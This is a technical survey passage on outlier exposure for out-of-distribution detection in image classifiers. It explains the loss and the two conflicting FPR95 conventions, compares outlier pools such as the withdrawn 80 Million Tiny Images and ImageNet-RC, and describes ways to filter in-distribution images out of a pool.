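# Choosing, Mining and Diversifying Auxiliary Outlier Datasets for Outlier Exposure

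## What outlier exposure does and how its results are measured

Outlier exposure (OE) trains a classifier to give low confidence on inputs that belong to none of its classes. The classifier trains on its labelled images as usual and, in the same run, on a second set of images from outside its classes, for which it is penalised for confident answers. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018) gave the method its name and usual form in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*.

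Outlier exposure addresses a known weakness of classifiers. A classifier with K classes computes K raw numbers, called logits, for each image. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing the result by the sum of all the exponentials. These probabilities add up to one for any image, so a classifier of cats and dogs that is given an airplane must divide all the probability between cat and dog. Ideally the split would be roughly even, but it is often very uneven.

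Ordinary training does not teach a classifier to be less confident on unfamiliar inputs. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that a classifier trained on cats and dogs learns only the features that separate them, so it can confidently label an airplane a dog if the airplane shares one of those features. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved a stronger result in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*. It concerns networks built from ReLU units, which pass positive values through and replace negative ones with zero. Such a network is linear within each of a finite number of regions. If almost any input is multiplied by larger and larger factors, it eventually stays inside one region, where the gaps between the logits grow with the factor and the top probability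 approaches 1. Pixel values have an upper limit, so the theorem does not apply directly to images, and the evidence for overconfidence on images is experimental.

In an example from Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, a classifier for CIFAR-10 (small photographs of ten kinds of animal and vehicle) gave confidence 1.0 to a CIFAR-10 image and 0.99 to a photograph of a house number. Shah (2026), in *Beyond Toy Benchmarks*, trained a classifier to sort apple leaves into healthy ones and four diseases, then tested it on flowers. In random pairs of one leaf and one flower, the flower got the lower confidence only 41.5% of the time, which is worse than the 50% expected by chance.

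Low confidence matters because a system can act on it. An OOD score is meant to be higher for unfamiliar inputs, and the usual one is the negative of the largest softmax probability. The builder sets a threshold, and when an image's score passes it, the system abstains, which means it withholds the classifier's answer and hands the image to a person, another sensor or a more cautious default. The better the scores separate familiar from unfamiliar images, the better this works, and OE aims to improve that separation.

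### The training objective

Hendrycks and colleagues start from a trained classifier f and fine-tune it to minimise this sum:

(average over labelled images of −log f_y(x)) + λ × (average over outliers of H(U; f(x′)))

In the first term, f_y(x) is the probability that the classifier gives to the correct class y of image x, so this is the ordinary classification loss. The second term takes an auxiliary outlier x′, an image from outside the known classes, and compares the classifier's output with the uniform distribution U, which puts 1/K on every class. The comparison is a cross-entropy:

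H(U; f(x′)) = −(1/K) × (log f_1(x′) + … + log f_K(x′))

The weight λ sets how much the outliers count. Hendrycks and colleagues used 0.5 for images and 1.0 for text. They chose these values using validation data separate from the final tests, and kept λ small enough that classification accuracy hardly changed.

Suppose there are ten classes, and the classifier gives an outlier a probability of 0.91 for one class and 0.01 for each of the other nine. The cross-entropy to the uniform distribution is −(ln 0.91 + 9 ln 0.01)/10, or about 4.15. A probability of 0.1 for every class would give the minimum, ln 10, or about 2.30. Nearly all of the 4.15 comes from the nine small probabilities, since −ln 0.01 is about 4.6 and −ln 0.91 is about 0.09.

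The gradient on each logit is the current probability minus 0.1. Training therefore pushes the top logit down with a strength of 0.81λ and each of the others up with a strength of 0.09λ. An outlier produces no gradient if the classifier already assigns equal probabilities to all classes. Much of the later interest in choosing outliers arises because a large collection can consist mostly of images that no longer contribute to training.

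Wan, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *AOE*, argue that the uniform target discards useful information about similarity between classes. For example, a school bus looks more like a truck than like a cat, but a target of equal probabilities erases that difference. *AOE* instead uses the classifier's own prediction as the target, softened by a learned temperature (a number that divides the logits before the softmax). Across three benchmarks, this lowered the rate of missed unfamiliar images by 0.64% to 9.11% compared with standard OE. Most of the gains were a little over 2%, so the uniform target still looks like a reasonable default.

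More fundamentally, Li and colleagues argue that doubt about which known class an image belongs to differs from doubt about whether it belongs to any of them, and that training for the first kind on selected images does not supply the second. This seems right in principle. Outliers give the classifier information about only the parts of the space outside its classes that they cover. Whether what it learns carries over to other images has to be tested, and depends heavily on the outlier collection.

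### The reject class and the energy margin

Later methods often keep the two-part objective and change the second part.

The **reject class** is a (K+1)th output, which the classifier learns to choose for every outlier under the ordinary classification loss. The probability of this output is the OOD score.

The **energy margin** loss of Liu and colleagues uses an image's energy, which is the negative logarithm of the summed exponentials of its logits. Energy tends to be lower for familiar images. The two images that the softmax scored at 1.0 and 0.99 had energies of −11.19 and −7.11. The loss adds a squared penalty whenever a labelled image's energy rises above one limit or an outlier's energy falls below a second, higher limit. The energy is then used as the OOD score.

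Three methods for picking outliers build on these variants. *ATOM* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2020) and *DOS* (Jiang, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) train with a reject class, while *POEM* (Ming, Fan and Li, 2022) uses the energy margin.

Shah tried all the variants on the apple leaves with the same 1,600 outliers from ImageNet-O, a set of images that classifiers trained on the large ImageNet collection tend to get confidently wrong. The last three columns below give the AUROC, the probability that a random unfamiliar image gets a higher OOD score than a random familiar one. Random scoring would give 0.5.

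| Method in Shah's test | Accuracy on leaves | Cars | Textures | Flowers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence, no outliers | 0.934 | 0.482 | 0.775 | 0.415 |
| Energy score, no outliers | 0.934 | 0.516 | 0.777 | 0.404 |
| OE with uniform target | 0.936 | 0.873 | 0.933 | 0.826 |
| Energy margin | 0.923 | 0.938 | 0.942 | 0.952 |
| Reject class | 0.944 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.999 |

Switching from softmax confidence to energy without any outliers barely changed the results. Training on the outliers produced nearly all of the improvement, even though none of them came from the test collections.

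The near-perfect score of the reject class is harder to interpret. Hendrycks and colleagues found classifiers with a reject option less competitive than ordinary ones, even with OE. Shah treats the reject class as an approximate upper bound and leaves it out of the comparison because it has labelled outliers, although the other two methods train on the same images. The reject-class network also started from general ImageNet weights, whereas the other two started from the trained leaf classifier, which may account for part of the gap. The three methods were compared on only one dataset, which is too little to rank them.

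### Names for the data

In-distribution (ID) data come from the same source and the same classes as the labelled training images. Out-of-distribution (OOD) data are test images that belong to none of the classifier's classes. Chen and colleagues reserve "OOD data" for these test images and call the auxiliary training images "outliers", and Ming and colleagues and Jiang and colleagues follow this usage. The distinction helps prevent testing on the same images that served as outliers, which would mostly measure memory.

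Inputs can also change without leaving the known classes. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a dog in a raincoat, which looks unlike the training photographs but is still a dog. Here, OOD data means only inputs that belong to none of the known classes, such as a fox shown to a classifier of cats and dogs.

The fox is also an example of near OOD, an input that resembles the known classes. A truck would be far OOD. In Shah's test, the flowers are near OOD, and the cars and textures are far OOD. These labels describe what an input shows and are only a rough guide to how hard it is to detect. For example, before any training on outliers, the leaf classifier did almost as badly on cars as on flowers.

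The auxiliary pool is the whole collection of available outliers, and the selected outliers are the ones the model trains on in a given epoch (one pass through the training data) or batch. The pool can be much larger than the selection. Ming and colleagues use ImageNet-RC, a version of ImageNet with its images shrunk to suit small-image classifiers. Their method draws 400,000 random candidates from it and trains on only 50,000 of them, the same number as the labelled images.

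### Two meanings of FPR95

AUROC summarizes a detector's performance over all possible thresholds, but a working system must use a single threshold. Papers therefore also report FPR95, the false positive rate at the threshold where the true positive rate is 95%. FPR95 depends on which images are defined as positives, and papers differ on this definition.

FPR95 is defined in two ways. Hendrycks and colleagues treat OOD images as the positive class, so their FPR95 is the share of ID images wrongly flagged as OOD when the threshold catches 95% of OOD images. In the ATOM, POEM and DOS papers, ID images are the positive class, so FPR95 is the share of OOD images wrongly accepted as ID when the threshold accepts 95% of ID images.

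A small invented example shows how far apart the two can be. Detector A scores 100 ID images and 100 OOD images as follows.

| OOD score | ID images | OOD images |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 5 |
| 0.2 | 70 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 5 |
| 0.4 | 25 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 90 |

To catch 95 OOD images, the system must flag every image that scores 0.3 or more. This also flags 30 familiar images, so FPR95 is 30% by the 2018 convention. The later papers' convention requires the system to accept 95 familiar images, which means accepting every image that scores 0.4 or less. This also accepts 10 OOD images, so FPR95 for the same detector is 10%.

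Now take a detector B that scores 90 ID images at 0.1, five at 0.7 and five at 0.9, and scores five OOD images at 0.2, 25 at 0.6 and 70 at 0.8. Its FPR95 is 10% with OOD as positive and 30% with ID as positive. A's FPR95 is therefore three times B's under one convention and a third of B's under the other. Both detectors have an AUROC of 0.935, which stays the same when the positive class is switched, as long as the scores are also negated.

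Hendrycks and colleagues reported an average FPR95 of 9.5% for OE on CIFAR-10, and Ming and colleagues reported 2.54% for POEM. These are rates of different errors, so the difference between them is meaningless. POEM's 2.54% can be compared with the 9.66% that Ming and colleagues got when they ran OE themselves with ID as positive, a figure that is close to 9.5% only by coincidence.

Several authors have noticed the problem. *No True State-of-the-Art?* (2021), which takes ID as positive, renames the 2018 measure a false negative rate. In *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023) found that some papers never define the positive class. *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects* (2023) addresses the problem with subscripts, FPR95_OOD and FPR95_ID. The benchmark *OpenOOD* (2022) uses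 the ID-positive version, and *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) still does.

The ID-positive version is more practical for someone building a system because they can set its threshold with familiar images alone. The OOD-positive version needs a sample of the unfamiliar images, which nobody has in advance.

The same threshold can miss far more outliers from one dataset than from another. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues tested ODIN, a method that rescales the softmax and slightly perturbs the input, at a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of CIFAR-10 images. ODIN missed 4.30% of the images from Tiny ImageNet, a set of everyday objects, but 50.92% of the images of house numbers. Its AUROC on the house numbers was still fairly high, at 89.9%.

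As of 2023, OE still improved OOD detection when a classifier started from a large pretrained model. Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP, a model pretrained on images and their captions, to recognise ten ImageNet classes. By the ID-positive measure, softmax confidence alone missed 23.40% of OOD images on average. OE with images from the other 990 ImageNet classes as outliers reduced this to 4.13%.

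### The choices left to the builder

The outlier exposure objective doesn't specify which outliers to use. A builder has to choose a source of images and remove any that show known classes, since these would train the classifier to be less confident in correct answers. The builder also has to decide how close the outliers should be to the known classes, and how many images and kinds of image to include. Training can draw from this pool at random or select the outliers that are hardest for the current model. If the pool is too narrow, mixing and transforming its images may widen it. The trained model then needs to be tested on OOD data that played no part in any of these decisions, with the positive class stated next to every FPR95.

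## Choosing a source of outlier images

Most builders take their auxiliary outliers from a large existing photograph collection. Most of the results below use images from 80 Million Tiny Images, which its creators withdrew in 2020, or from ImageNet, which exists in several sizes and subsets. Outlier exposure gives every outlier the same target, so training doesn't use the collection's labels, though they can help a builder find and remove images of known classes.

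| Pool | Size | Resolution | Contents | Classifiers it suits | Availability in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 Million Tiny Images | 79 million | 32 × 32 | Web search results for about 75,000 nouns | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, house numbers | None: its creators withdrew it in 2020 |
| TI-300K | 300,000 | 32 × 32 | Random sample of Tiny Images | The same | Shared with the 2018 outlier exposure code, but part of the withdrawn collection |
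| ImageNet-RC | About 1.2 million | Reduced for 32 × 32 classifiers | Photographs from ImageNet's 1,000 standard classes | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | Anyone with ImageNet can make it |
| Tiny ImageNet | 100,000 | 64 × 64 | 200 ImageNet classes, cropped to the object | CIFAR-10 | In use |
| ImageNet-22K without the 1,000 standard classes | About 13 million | Full-size photographs | About 21,000 classes | Places365, Tiny ImageNet | Through ImageNet, whose contents have changed between versions |
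| ImageNet-21K-P | About 12 million | Full-size photographs | About 11,000 classes, without the rarest ones | ImageNet-1K (the 1,000 standard classes) | In use |
| Held-out ImageNet classes | About 1.2 million | Full-size photographs | 990 of the 1,000 standard classes | ImageNet-10 (the other ten) | Through ImageNet |

Low resolution makes some outlier datasets unsuitable for some classifiers. Hendrycks and colleagues used Tiny Images for classifiers of 32 × 32 images, but found it too coarse for Tiny ImageNet and for Places365, a set of 1.8 million photographs of scenes, so they used ImageNet-22K for those. Enlarged thumbnails are blurry, and a classifier could learn to recognize outliers by the blur rather than by what the pictures show.

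### How Tiny Images was built and why its creators withdrew it

Torralba, Fergus and Freeman built Tiny Images at MIT to see how well simple recognition methods would work with an enormous number of examples. They started from the concrete nouns in WordNet, a database of English words organised by meaning. A program searched for each noun on seven image search engines, shrank the results to 32 × 32 pixels and labelled each image with the noun used to find it. This produced 79,302,017 images for 75,062 nouns. *Tiny images*, an early technical report on the project, describes the labels as loose because nobody had checked that the images matched their nouns.

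The loose labels in Tiny Images did no harm in outlier exposure, which needed only a broad range of images. Tiny Images also suited work on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 because both are labelled subsets of it. The outliers therefore had the same size, origin and processing as the CIFAR images, and differed mainly in what they showed.

The collection was withdrawn because its list of nouns had not been checked. WordNet contains slurs, and the program had searched for them along with the other words. *Large image datasets* (Prabhu and Birhane, 2020) gives examples of the resulting categories and the number of images in each. VentureBeat's *MIT takes down 80 Million Tiny Images data set* reported nearly 2,000 images under one racist slur, as well as photographs taken up women's skirts. The collection's creators had estimated that 23% of the images, or about 18 million, contained people, and Prabhu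 and Birhane list the number obtained with consent as zero.

The creators withdrew the collection at the end of June 2020, after the technology news site The Register alerted MIT to the problem. In a notice reprinted in The Next Web's *MIT removes huge dataset* (2020), they attributed the offensive categories to automated collection from WordNet nouns, ruled out putting the images back online, and asked researchers to stop using the collection and delete any copies. They decided against cleaning it because there were too many images, and they were too small for inspectors to be sure of catching everything. Their original paper had pointed out that people can still recognise most objects and scenes at 32 × 32 pixels, but cleaning the collection would have required finding every offensive image.

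*Pitfalls in Machine Learning Research* (2020) concludes that even a few bad images can cancel out the advantage of a very large dataset. Outlier pools have a milder version of this problem, because a collection too large to inspect for offensive images is also too large to check for known classes.

More than 1,700 papers had cited Tiny Images by the time it was withdrawn, according to VentureBeat. In outlier exposure, the withdrawal affected the CIFAR results most. Hendrycks and colleagues used Tiny Images for all their CIFAR experiments, and Chen and colleagues used it as their default pool, so nobody can repeat those experiments exactly without going against the withdrawal notice. Chen and colleagues also used held-out data from Tiny Images to choose how hard ATOM's selected outliers should be, so anyone who changes the pool should choose that setting again.

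Ming and colleagues made ImageNet-RC their main pool in 2022 but still reported an extra run with Tiny Images, two years after its withdrawal. Jiang and colleagues used ImageNet-RC and TI-300K, which they took from the public code for outlier exposure. The images in TI-300K have the same origin and processing as the rest of Tiny Images, but the creators asked people to delete their copies and made no exception for subsets. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 also come from Tiny Images, and both are still standard benchmarks.

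### What real photographs achieved in 2018

Hendrycks and colleagues fine-tuned most of their image classifiers with outliers for ten epochs, then tested them on several collections not used in training. The table gives averages over those collections and ten runs. FPR95 here follows the 2018 convention, which counts familiar images wrongly flagged as outliers.

| Known classes | Pool | FPR95 without outliers | FPR95 with OE | AUROC without outliers | AUROC with OE |
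|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | Tiny Images | 6.3 | 0.1 | 98.0 | 100.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | Tiny Images | 34.9 | 9.5 | 89.3 | 97.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | Tiny Images | 62.7 | 38.5 | 73.1 | 87.9 |
| Tiny ImageNet | ImageNet-22K | 66.3 | 14.0 | 64.9 | 92.2 |
| Places365 | ImageNet-22K | 63.5 | 28.2 | 66.5 | 90.6 |

OE helped in every case, even where the pool looked nothing like the test images. For example, training the house-number classifier with natural photographs as outliers cut its false alarm rate on the icon and emoji test from 11.4% to 0.3%. CIFAR-100 remained difficult, as the detector still had to flag more than a third of familiar images to catch 95% of unfamiliar ones.

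The same researchers also tried making outliers instead of collecting them, by adding random noise to familiar images. The classifier quickly memorised the noise pattern and became no better at detecting new kinds of image. This is to be expected, because the training objective rewards the classifier for separating the given outliers from familiar images by any cue, and when every outlier is noisy, detecting noise is enough.

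Generated images did somewhat better. A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains an image generator against a second network that tries to tell its output from real pictures. In 2018, Lee and colleagues devised a GAN that makes images near the classifier's decision boundary, and Hendrycks and colleagues tested it with its published code. On CIFAR-10, FPR95 worsened from 32.3% without outliers to 37.3% with the GAN, although AUROC improved slightly, from 88.1% to 89.6%. Fine-tuning the same classifier on real photographs then reduced FPR95 to 11.8%. On CIFAR-100, the corresponding FPR95 figures were 66.6%, 66.2% and 49.0%.

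The GAN's inventors had tuned a new network for each test collection. Hendrycks and colleagues ran a stricter test, using the default settings and one network for all the collections. This seems fairer, since a builder can't tune for inputs that nobody has seen yet. The real images probably did better because they were more varied. A generator trained on ten classes mostly makes variations on those classes, while a web collection includes thousands of things that weren't in the generator's training data.

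In 2018, GANs of this type could not reliably produce images as large as those in Tiny ImageNet, but image generators have improved greatly since then. *Subspace Learning with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Shen, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes DREAM-OOD, a later method that uses a diffusion model to make photo-realistic outliers. The 2018 comparison therefore provides little evidence about the outliers current generators could supply.

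The choice between real pools made little difference in one early test on text. When Hendrycks and colleagues replaced outlier sentences from Wikipedia with text from Project Gutenberg, a library of old books, the AUROC for a movie-review classifier rose only from 89.3% to 90.1%. The effects were much larger in later experiments with images.

### Swapping one image pool for another

Three groups have trained the same method with two different image pools. All three used DenseNet, a common type of image network. The table shows FPR95 by the later convention, which counts the unfamiliar images missed. Each figure is an average over the same six test collections: house numbers, textures, Places365, iSUN (also scenes), and cropped and resized versions of the scene collection LSUN.

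| Known classes | Method | Source | With Tiny Images or TI-300K | With ImageNet-RC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | ATOM | Chen and colleagues | 32.30 (Tiny Images) | 15.49 |
| CIFAR-100 | OE, random outliers | Jiang and colleagues | 47.1 (TI-300K) | 10.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | Energy margin, random outliers | Jiang and colleagues | 37.7 (TI-300K) | 9.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | Reject class, random outliers | Jiang and colleagues | 39.9 (TI-300K) | 7.6 |
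| CIFAR-100 | POEM | Jiang and colleagues | 55.7 (TI-300K) | 6.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | DOS | Jiang and colleagues | 24.4 (TI-300K) | 3.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | OE, random outliers | Ming and colleagues | 4.33 (Tiny Images) | 9.66 |
| CIFAR-10 | Energy margin, random outliers | Ming and colleagues | 3.38 (Tiny Images) | 4.62 |
| CIFAR-10 | POEM | Ming and colleagues | 1.56 (Tiny Images) | 2.54 |

Every method performs much better with ImageNet-RC than with the thumbnails on CIFAR-100, but the reverse is true on CIFAR-10, where the thumbnails are better by a few percentage points at most.

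The same reversal appears between two papers. Chen and colleagues ran OE and two other random-outlier methods, SOFL and CCU, with Tiny Images, and Ming and colleagues ran the same three with ImageNet-RC. On CIFAR-100, the miss rates were 43% to 49% with Tiny Images and about 19% with ImageNet-RC. On CIFAR-10, they were 3% to 4% with Tiny Images and 5% to 10% with ImageNet-RC. The better pool therefore seems to depend more on the known classes than on the training method.

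Comparisons between papers need care. With ImageNet-RC as the pool for CIFAR-100, Ming and colleagues measured 19.54% for OE, while Jiang and colleagues measured 10.0% with the same type of network. Jiang and colleagues also list four older methods under ImageNet-RC whose averages almost exactly match the Tiny Images results of Chen and colleagues. For example, they list SOFL at 43.4%, and Chen and colleagues reported 43.36%, but Ming and colleagues got 19.32% with ImageNet-RC. Those four rows are almost certainly Tiny Images results, and they make the newer methods look better by comparison than they should.

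Changing the pool can also change how methods rank. Among the six methods that Jiang and colleagues trained with both pools, POEM came second with ImageNet-RC and last with TI-300K.

The small size of TI-300K is probably not the main reason for its poor results, though Jiang and colleagues attribute them to it. Tiny Images has more than sixty times as many images as ImageNet-RC, yet on CIFAR-100 ATOM missed twice as many unfamiliar images with Tiny Images as with ImageNet-RC. OE on CIFAR-100 also did about equally badly with all of Tiny Images (49.21% in tests by Chen and colleagues) and with the 300,000-image sample (47.1%). These two figures come from different papers, but they give no sign that the other 79 million images would have helped.

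Pool size may matter more to methods that search the pool for hard outliers. ATOM normally examines 400,000 candidates per epoch, more than TI-300K contains, and POEM's performance fell the most when the pool shrank. Training on 300,000 random images from ImageNet-RC would separate the effect of size from the other differences between the two pools.

Tiny Images covers about 75 times as many nouns as ImageNet-RC has classes, so breadth alone cannot explain the CIFAR-100 results either. Overlap with the known classes could be a better explanation for the reversal. ImageNet's 1,000 standard classes include more than a hundred dog breeds and dozens of kinds of bird, and dogs and birds are classes in CIFAR-10 but not in CIFAR-100. Unless those images are removed, a CIFAR-10 classifier that trains on ImageNet-RC learns to assign low confidence to many dogs and birds. This explanation fits the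 results, but none of the three groups' pool swaps isolates the effect of overlap.

Tiny Images went through the same processing pipeline as CIFAR, but ImageNet-RC was shrunk separately from larger photographs. A classifier might learn to recognise traces of that shrinking, and would then do well on any test collection with similar traces. In the CIFAR-100 experiments, OE's miss rate with ImageNet-RC fell from 45.7% to 0.0% on the resized LSUN scenes and from 48.6% to 0.0% on iSUN. Image content alone seems unlikely to explain perfect detection of these two collections, since OE with the same pool still missed 30.9% of Places365.

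Such traces are unlikely to explain the whole difference. Without those two collections, OE's average over the other four still falls from 47.1% to 15.0%. ImageNet-RC gave lower averages but was not better on every test set. With the energy margin, the miss rate on house numbers rose from 20.6% with TI-300K to 34.0% with ImageNet-RC. Processing could also contribute to the reversal. On CIFAR-10, the detectors already missed so few outliers with Tiny Images that a helpful trace could hardly have lowered the miss rate further.

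Size looks like the weakest of the three explanations. Overlap with the known classes and shared processing are both plausible, and the difference matters because an advantage from cleaner content should carry over to new inputs, while one from resizing traces may disappear outside the benchmark.

### Matching the pool to the classifier

Recent work has mostly moved to outlier pools derived from ImageNet. In 2026, Shen and colleagues used Tiny ImageNet as the pool for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-21K-P for ImageNet-1K, and Shah's leaf experiments used images from ImageNet-O.

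A huge pool does not guarantee good detection, as the full ImageNet task shows. In tests by Shen and colleagues, standard OE reduced the share of missed images from 52.21% to 13.76% on CIFAR-10, but only from 75.23% to 61.94% on ImageNet-1K, even though the pool was about a hundred times larger. Mahalanobis++, a score that needs no outliers, missed 49.54% on the same ImageNet tests. The comparison is imperfect because the network used for Mahalanobis++ classified familiar images less accurately than the fine-tuned one (68.72% against 75.90%). Still, the pool does not seem to have been the limit, since a new training loss that Shen and colleagues call RecOE lowered the miss rate to 36.32% with the same outliers.

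Held-out classes have worked well as outliers when there are few known classes. Jiang and colleagues trained a network from scratch on ten ImageNet classes, and OE with the other 990 as outliers reduced the miss rate from 66.95% to 23.78%. In a harder test by Shen and colleagues, with 100 known classes and 800 others as outliers, OE still missed 69.17%. The two experiments used different networks and different known classes, so comparing them doesn't show how much of the gap comes from the number of known classes.

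A reasonable rule is to choose outliers that differ from the labelled images in what they show and in as little else as possible. In practice, this means starting from the resolution at which the classifier works:

- **Small images, as in CIFAR:** ImageNet-RC is the best-tested pool that is still available. Its dogs, birds and other familiar objects need to come out first if they are among the known classes.
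- **Full-size everyday photographs:** ImageNet-21K-P is the natural starting point, again without the known classes.
- **A small subset of ImageNet:** the remaining classes provide outliers with the same origin and photographic style.
- **A specialist subject, such as leaf disease:** a general pool is worth trying before anyone collects a special one, since Shah's leaf classifier improved greatly with one.

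Outliers from any pool should go through the same cropping, resizing and compression steps as the labelled images. If two suitable pools are available, training once with each is worthwhile, because the better pool for CIFAR-10 was the worse one for CIFAR-100. The images used to choose between them should not come from either pool or appear in the final test. Any older method in the comparison needs to be rerun with the chosen pool, since a published figure from another pool can be off by a factor of four or more.

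## Removing familiar images and giveaway cues from the pool

A raw pool tends to contain some images of the known classes, a problem researchers call contamination. It may also differ from the ID data in superficial ways, such as sharpness or compression, which lets the classifier easily spot outliers regardless of what they show.

### How contamination does its damage

Take a pool of 300,000 images, 2% of which show known classes. The classification loss pushes the classifier towards confident answers on images like these, while the 6,000 in the pool push it the other way. Augustin and Hein (2020), in *Out-distribution aware Self-training in an Open World Setting*, worked out where the two forces balance. Let p_in(x) and p_all(x) be the densities of image x in the ID data and in the pool. If the two losses have equal weight, the ideal classifier gives class k the probability

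(p_in(k|x) × p_in(x) + p_all(x)/K) / (p_in(x) + p_all(x))

For an image whose class is certain, the top probability is (1 + r/K)/(1 + r), where K is the number of classes and r is the pool density divided by the ID density. If there are ten classes and 2% of the pool looks just like the labelled data, r is 0.02 and the top probability drops only from 1 to 0.98.

Mining for hard outliers makes this contamination worse. The classifier is confident about familiar images, so they rank among the hardest "outliers". If a builder trains on the hardest 30,000 and all 6,000 familiar images are among them, contamination rises to 20% and the ideal top probability falls to 0.85. Chen and colleagues expect real pools to contain a fair number of in-distribution images, which is one reason to skip the hardest outliers when mining.

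Contamination can also be concentrated in one class. Dogs make up more than a tenth of unfiltered ImageNet-RC, so when a CIFAR-10 classifier trains on it, dogs are about as common among the outliers as among the labelled images. If the two sets of dogs looked the same, r would be about 1 and the ideal confidence in a dog would be only 0.55. In practice the classifier can partly avoid this loss of confidence by learning to tell ImageNet's dogs from CIFAR's. Only superficial differences separate them, so contamination encourages the use of giveaway cues.

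Accuracy is a poor way to detect the harm from familiar images in the pool, because the formula leaves the classes in the same order. In *LoD*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) ran OE on CIFAR-100 with pools that were 10% or 90% familiar images. The model missed 7.10% of unfamiliar images with the 10% pool and 18.89% with the 90% pool (FPR95 with ID as positive). Accuracy was nearly the same, at 72.02% and 71.65%.

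### Finding the familiar images

Hendrycks and colleagues removed from Tiny Images every image that also appears in CIFAR, but this probably left in place most of the other images that show CIFAR's classes. Augustin and Hein put the ratio at roughly 100 unrelated images for every image of a CIFAR-10 class. That would mean nearly 800,000 images of those classes in the full collection, compared with only 60,000 images in CIFAR-10 itself. TI-300K may be cleaner. Rafiee, Gholamipoorfard and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Supervised Anomaly Detection by Self-Distillation and Negative Sampling*, describe it as a sample without images of the classes in CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Places365 and LSUN.

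The easiest way to filter a pool is by label. In a pool organised by WordNet, the builder looks up each known class and removes it along with every narrower term beneath it, such as each breed under "dog". This works fairly well for ImageNet and less well for Tiny Images, whose labels nobody checked. Even a correct label usually names only one thing in the picture, so a photograph labelled "sofa" may also show a dog. The builder also has to know what each class covers. CIFAR-10's trucks exclude pickup trucks, which are a class in CIFAR-100, so removing everything under "truck" would discard legitimate outliers. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) points out that some standard test collections also contain ImageNet classes, so a detector is penalised for correctly accepting a familiar image.

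Duplicate search looks for copies of particular images. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) searched Tiny Images using GIST, a numerical summary of an image's layout, and removed every image within a set distance of a CIFAR-10 test image. This removed about a million images, or a hundred for every test image, so most were probably lookalikes rather than copies. When only exact duplicates had been removed, the classifiers scored 0.5 to 2 percentage points higher on deliberately altered test images, presumably because near-duplicates remained.

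CIFAR's creators missed some near-duplicates within their own datasets. *Do We Train on Test Data?* (2019) found near-duplicates in the training set for 3.3% of CIFAR-10 test images and 10% of CIFAR-100 test images, and concluded that no automatic filter works well. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) used several distance measures and then checked the closest pairs by eye, which is slower but safer. Even a careful duplicate search will miss new images of a familiar class, such as a photograph of a different dog.

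To remove familiar images, the builder needs a model that measures similarity of content. *Predictive Sample Assignment for Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) sorts the pool by energy. The researchers first train on the labelled images alone for 30 epochs and record those images' energies. For CIFAR-10, they then add a pool image to the labelled data, under its predicted class, if it scores as more familiar than 90% of the labelled images. They treat it as an outlier if it scores as less familiar than 70% of them, and otherwise leave it out for that epoch.

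The method was tested on CIFAR-10 with Tiny ImageNet as the pool, including images from the known classes. Standard OE missed 50.53% of unfamiliar images, worse than the 46.03% missed by a classifier trained without outliers. The new method missed 13.06%. It also adds a loss and a round of retraining, so sorting doesn't explain the whole gap, but without the doubtful middle group the miss rate rose to 20.49%. It rose further, to 49.07%, with a filter so strict that the only outliers were images that scored as less familiar than every labelled image.

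Geng and colleagues avoid thresholds by labelling the whole pool as an extra class. The loss falls steadily for outliers, which fit that label, but stays higher for familiar images, where the label conflicts with the labelled data. They then cluster the pool into two groups by average loss and use the low-loss group as outliers. In tests where the known and unknown classes came from the same dataset, this cut the average miss rate from 36.69% for OE to 13.41% when the pool was 90% familiar, and from 20.09% for OE to 12.59% when it was 10% familiar.

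These gains may not carry over to an ordinary outlier pool. The outliers in those experiments belonged to the same classes as the test images, which standard OE rules out. The algorithm also always makes two groups, so if only 2% of the pool is familiar, it might split the clean outliers instead. *Medix* (Abbas, Falahati and colleagues, 2025) has a similar difficulty. It removes the images whose gradients pull the pool's median away from the average gradient of the labelled data, and it proves an upper limit on the share of familiar images that an ideal version would wrongly discard. The limit includes the term π/(1 − π), where π is the share of outliers in the pool. This term reaches 100% once half the pool consists of outliers, and the limit then guarantees nothing.

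Both methods were designed for images that a deployed system collects as it runs. *How Does Unlabeled Data Provably Help Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (2024) studies this setting, where familiar images may well be the majority. For a downloaded pool, it is probably better to start by filtering on labels and then inspecting the images. If 2% of the pool is familiar, a random sample of 500 images will contain about ten familiar ones. Sorting the pool by an ordinary classifier's confidence and inspecting the few hundred highest-scoring images should turn up many more.

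### Training that tolerates contamination

Fukuda and Aizawa (2024), in *Taylor Outlier Exposure*, leave the familiar images in the pool and weaken their effect. They model the pool as a mixture:

pool = (1 − π) × ID data + π × clean outliers

They call π the noise ratio, although a higher π means a cleaner pool.

Their starting point is that an ordinary classifier gives most familiar images a probability close to 1 for one class and close to 0 for the rest. The OE loss averages −log p over the classes, and the tiny probabilities make it very large. Fukuda and Aizawa replace −log p with the first t terms of its Taylor series around p = 1:

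(1 − p) + (1 − p)²/2 + (1 − p)³/3 + … + (1 − p)^t/t

(Their paper prints factorials in the denominators, which looks like a slip. With factorials the sum would stop changing after about ten terms, yet their results differ between t = 20 and t = 30.)

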